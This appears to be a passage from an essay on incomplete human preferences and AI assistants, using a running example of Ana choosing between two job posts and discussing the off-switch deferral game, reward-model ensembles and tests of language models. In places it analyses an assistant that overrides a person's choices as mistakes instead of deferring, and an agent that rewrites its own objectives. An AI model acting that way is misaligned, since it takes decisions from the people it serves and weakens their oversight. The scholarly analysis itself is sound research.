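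Training data rarely make this possible, because they seldom include the same person answering the same question many times. Pooling people's answers also makes it impossible to tell whether people disagree with each other or each have a gap in their ranking. If a thousand annotators each had one exact weight and a complete ranking, and their weights were spread out as Ana's are, about 87% of them would pick A, and the totals would look the same if everyone had a gap instead. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) applies Chang's notion of parity to disagreement between people and treats the choice between stakeholders' views as a political matter, which would be a strange way to treat Ana's indecision about her own life.

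### When an assistant should ask

Apparent noise affects whether an assistant has any reason to consult Ana. Benavoli and colleagues study this with a game that Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues devised. The assistant has a plan, and it can carry out the plan, leave things as they are, or defer. If it defers, the person either approves the plan or switches the assistant off. The assistant gets whatever utility she gets, but it has to infer her utility function from her earlier choices. If she has a single utility function, the best action depends on two things:

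| | Assistant uncertain of her utility | Assistant certain of her utility |
|---|---|---|
| She makes no mistakes | Deferring is always optimal | Deferring is as good as the best alternative |
| She makes mistakes | It depends on how much of each there is | Deferring is never optimal |

Suppose the assistant is certain that Ana's weight is 0.5 and thinks she chooses the wrong post by mistake 13% of the time. Accepting A is worth 5.0. Deferring to her is worth 4.93, because she would pick A 87% of the time and B otherwise, so the assistant accepts A without asking. It treats a choice of B as a mistake to prevent, although B is the better post at some of the weights she accepts.

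Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which the assistant saw 30 noisy choices. An assistant that kept only its best estimate of the person's utility never deferred. Assistants that tracked their uncertainty sometimes deferred, even when they calculated it only roughly.

Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people report gaps in their preferences and having the assistant learn several utility functions. In a small demonstration, a simulated person with two utility functions could keep more than one option from a menu. After 100 choices among 60 options, the program had learned a pair of functions that would produce the same choices. They also prove that if such a person makes no mistakes, deferring to her is never dominated, whether or not the assistant is certain about her utilities.

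They regard this as essentially the same guarantee as before, but "never dominated" is weaker than "always optimal". Accepting A for Ana isn't dominated either, because A is better than B at a weight of 0.6. They say the assistant stays undecided in such cases and takes no action. Allowing gaps removes a bad reason for overruling Ana, but the assistant still needs an instruction to ask her when it is undecided.

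The model also assumes that the person keeps the status quo unless she finds the plan better, much like Bewley's rule of inertia. If Ana already lives near her mother, deferring and doing nothing both leave her with B, so asking her achieves nothing in the model. In reality, she might take the chance to commit to one of the posts. And if she makes ordinary mistakes as well as having gaps in her preferences, an assistant that is certain of her utilities again does worse by deferring. An assistant therefore needs to be uncertain about her utilities as well as record the gaps.

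### Whether the average weight is Ana's

A defender of completion can also use Lemma 4 to support their view. Benavoli and colleagues describe the mean weight as the one the person *intends* to use, with some variation around it. If Ana intends to use 0.5, then 0.5 looks very much like her true weight. Forced comparisons would then have revealed a ranking she already had, and averaging many picks would be a sensible way to remove the noise.

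But her picks would look much the same if she had no such intention. If every weight from 0.4 to 0.6 were equally likely to come to mind, she would still pick A 78% of the time, and the reward model would still rank A first. In that case, the mean only summarizes what happens to be on her mind when someone asks. If the assistant usually asks after she has called her mother, her mean might fall to 0.43. With the same strength as before, she would pick A 39% of the time, and the same procedure would rank B first.

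If the average of 0.5 is hers, it should stay the same when the assistant varies the timing, wording and order of its questions, and she should recognize it as her own when she sees it. The lemma can't settle whether it is hers, because it assumes the average and derives the picks from it.

### Detecting a hard choice

In 2021 the philosopher Bryce Goodman argued that hard choices set a "hard limit" on AI that makes decisions. Wang thinks Goodman's analysis is too narrow because it covers only two kinds of machine learning, and Wang traces the problem to optimization in general. An optimizer with several objectives usually either adds them up with fixed weights, which always produces a winner or a tie, or lists the options that no alternative matches or beats on every objective, known as the Pareto set. This list includes options Ana would reject at every acceptable weight. It also doesn't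 distinguish her from Ben, because A and B are both on it whether the person is indifferent between them or unable to rank them.

Checking how evenly a system spreads its probability over the options doesn't help identify incomplete preferences, because ignorance and indifference can also produce an even spread.

Wang suggests using an ensemble of reward models, each with slightly different weights. If every model ranks A above B, the agent prefers A. If every model scores them equally, it is indifferent. If the models disagree, the agent faces a hard choice, and a small improvement to A won't be enough to make them agree. Each model corresponds to one utility function in the set that represents the agent's preferences. Wang hasn't tested whether this would work in practice, but he expects it to be slower and more expensive than a single model.

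The ensemble resembles robust optimization, an established technique that represents uncertainty about the weights as a continuous range. Wang distinguishes the two because engineers using robust optimization assume that a correct set of weights exists and are uncertain what it is, whereas he assumes that there isn't one. The difference affects how the ensemble has to be trained. If engineers fitted all its models to Ana's forced picks, with enough data every model would rank A above B, because she picks A 87% of the time. Her gap would disappear from the ensemble although nothing about her had changed. To keep it, the engineers would have to build her range of weights into the models and learn that range from something other than how often she picks each option.

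Developers could ask people directly whether two options are incommensurable, but Wang doubts that this would work on a large scale. Most people don't have the concept, and he thinks they couldn't reliably distinguish incommensurability from indifference or uncertainty. He seems too pessimistic about indifference, since Nielsen and Rigotti's participants hardly ever said "I don't know" about identical gambles. Annotators don't need the concept either, since their responses to a series of slightly improved options can help distinguish incommensurability from indifference. Uncertainty is harder to rule out, because "I don't know" can also mean that someone lacks a fact.

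### Deferring, picking or resolving

Once an agent has identified a hard choice, it still has to do something. Wang considers three responses.

An AI system can *defer* to a person, as Chang recommends. This suits Ana, who has until Friday and wants to decide for herself, but not a self-driving car, which may face many hard choices in a single journey. Handing each of them to the driver would defeat the purpose of the car and could be dangerous. Wang thinks the same is probably true of automated trading and some medical and military systems.

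It can *pick arbitrarily*, such as at random. This is fast, uses few resources, and may be fairer than a fixed rule. Wang sees nothing wrong with picking between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona this way, but he thinks a random pick is often inappropriate for a choice as grave as the one Sartre's student faced. He adds that randomizing breaks the causal link between an agent's internal state and its actions, which partly releases the agent from responsibility.

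Alternatively, the agent can *resolve* the choice, which for Wang means changing its own objectives through deliberation until it has a preference. He knows of no technology that does this as people do. Existing systems can modify their reward functions to a limited extent, but people design the process and its purposes. An agent that could do this might drift towards goals nobody wanted, and its decisions would be harder to explain. There may also be trade-offs that people should make even if a machine can make them. In favour of this option, Wang says that an agent could be accountable for a hard choice only if it had resolved the choice itself, but he concedes that most philosophers doubt whether AI agents can be accountable at all.

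For Ana, that third response has little merit. An assistant that changed its own objectives until it preferred A would have a preference of its own but would know no more about Ana's.

People can also have more say in decisions that are too fast for deferral than the three responses suggest. Nobody can consult a driver in half a second, but the manufacturer can ask people beforehand how cautious the car should be, and drivers can adjust the setting later. In Wang's own example of donated livers, the allocation rule ranks patients automatically, but policymakers have time to choose the rule. Ana could similarly authorize a working weight for small decisions that can't wait. Choosing the weight is still hard, but someone entitled to choose it has time to think.

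### The case for a single score

A single score has real advantages. Standard training methods need one number to increase, and a reward model can score answers that nobody has ever compared. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who want to replace scores in many settings, agree that any alternative has to be similarly compact, since a list of all the comparisons a person would make would be enormous and would give no guidance in new situations. They suggest several formats that leave room for gaps:

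- *vector-valued rewards*, which keep a separate number for each value
- *interval-valued utilities*, which give each option a range
- *conditional preference networks*, which record what someone prefers on one feature given the others

They think learning a single reward suits narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against one another. That probably covers much of what chatbots do. For broader roles, they would align AI with norms suited to the role, such as those of a good assistant. Wang replies that such norms can also conflict, and would produce hard choices of their own.

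A reward model also ranks answers, not the things the answers are about. Suppose Ana asks a chatbot which job to take. The answer "Neither is clearly better, and here is what each would mean for you" can have the highest score, so a chatbot with a complete ranking of answers can leave her jobs unranked. Whether it does depends on whether annotators prefer that kind of answer to a confident recommendation. This defence works for a chatbot that only gives advice. It works less well for an agent that accepts jobs on her behalf, because the agent's possible actions include taking each job, and its scores must rank those actions.

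Defenders of a single score can also replace gaps in a ranking with uncertainty. The assistant would assume that Ana has one exact weight, treat every value from 0.4 to 0.6 as equally likely, and ask her about the weight when her answer might matter. The computer scientist Peter Eckersley argued that AI systems making high-stakes decisions shouldn't have precise objective functions. In 2019 he considered both rankings with gaps and probability distributions over complete rankings.

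The substitute often produces the right behaviour, but the reason for that behaviour can easily disappear. If Ana knows her weight and the assistant doesn't, accepting A has an expected score of 5.0, and asking her first has an expected score of 5.04. The gain is tiny because B is better only at the lower end of the range, and never by more than 0.4. If the time a question takes would reduce her score by more than 0.04, the assistant should act without asking. It will also become more confident as it collects more picks. Once it is sure that her weight is between 0.45 and 0.55, A scores higher at every weight it considers possible, so it has no reason to ask.

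Evidence should reduce uncertainty about a fact, but it may not narrow a gap in Ana's preferences. Designers could stop the assistant from narrowing its range of utility functions, but that range would then effectively be a set of utility functions rather than a measure of uncertainty. Benavoli and colleagues recommend representing uncertainty and gaps separately, so that the assistant is uncertain about *which set* of utility functions Ana has. More evidence can then make the assistant more certain of her set without narrowing it.

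### Indecision in language models

Researchers have begun to test whether language models have complete preferences. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues had models choose between many pairs of outcomes and fitted a noisy utility to each outcome. Larger models gave more decisive and consistent answers, and the researchers took this as a sign that the models' preferences were becoming more complete.

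But the models had to name one of the two options, so the test has the same weakness as forced comparisons with people. Ana would pick A 87% of the time and would look fairly decisive. The study also asked each question in both orders and averaged the answers. Under this method, a model that always names the first option listed gets an even split, which the fitted utilities represent as indifference, although a gap in its preferences could produce the same habit. The results are good evidence that larger models answer forced questions more consistently, but little evidence of what those models would do if they could decline.

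In a 2025 study of kidney allocation, John Dickerson, Hadi Hosseini and colleagues let several leading models toss a coin instead of choosing between two patients. The models rarely did so, whereas people given similar choices often do. Training on a small number of examples brought the models closer to people's behaviour. Whether a person or a model tosses a coin doesn't prove whether their ranking of the patients is complete. But a system meant to stand in for people would be deciding cases that many of them would rather leave to chance.

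Wang holds that no existing study shows a language model identifying options as incommensurable. Studies of models' economic rationality assume that every pair of options is ranked or equal, and studies of moral dilemmas examine conflicts between principles, which can arise whether or not the options are comparable. He also thinks a model that recommends Lisbon over Barcelona isn't really choosing between them, because it has no stake in the weather or the seafood. He doubts that choices alone could ever distinguish incommensurability from equality or uncertainty.

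Researchers can at least distinguish a gap in preferences from equality. A researcher could describe Ana's values to a model, allow "neither, and they aren't equal" as an answer, and improve A in steps from a work score of 7 to 8.5. At every step, B still leads at a weight of 0.4 and A at 0.6. A model that represented her values correctly would therefore rank each version of A above the last, but decline to rank any of them against B. It should choose A when the work score reached 10. If the researcher also stated all the relevant facts, ignorance about the jobs would be a less likely explanation for declining to rank them. The test would measure whether the model can represent Ana's gaps, without requiring anyone to decide whether the model has preferences of its own.
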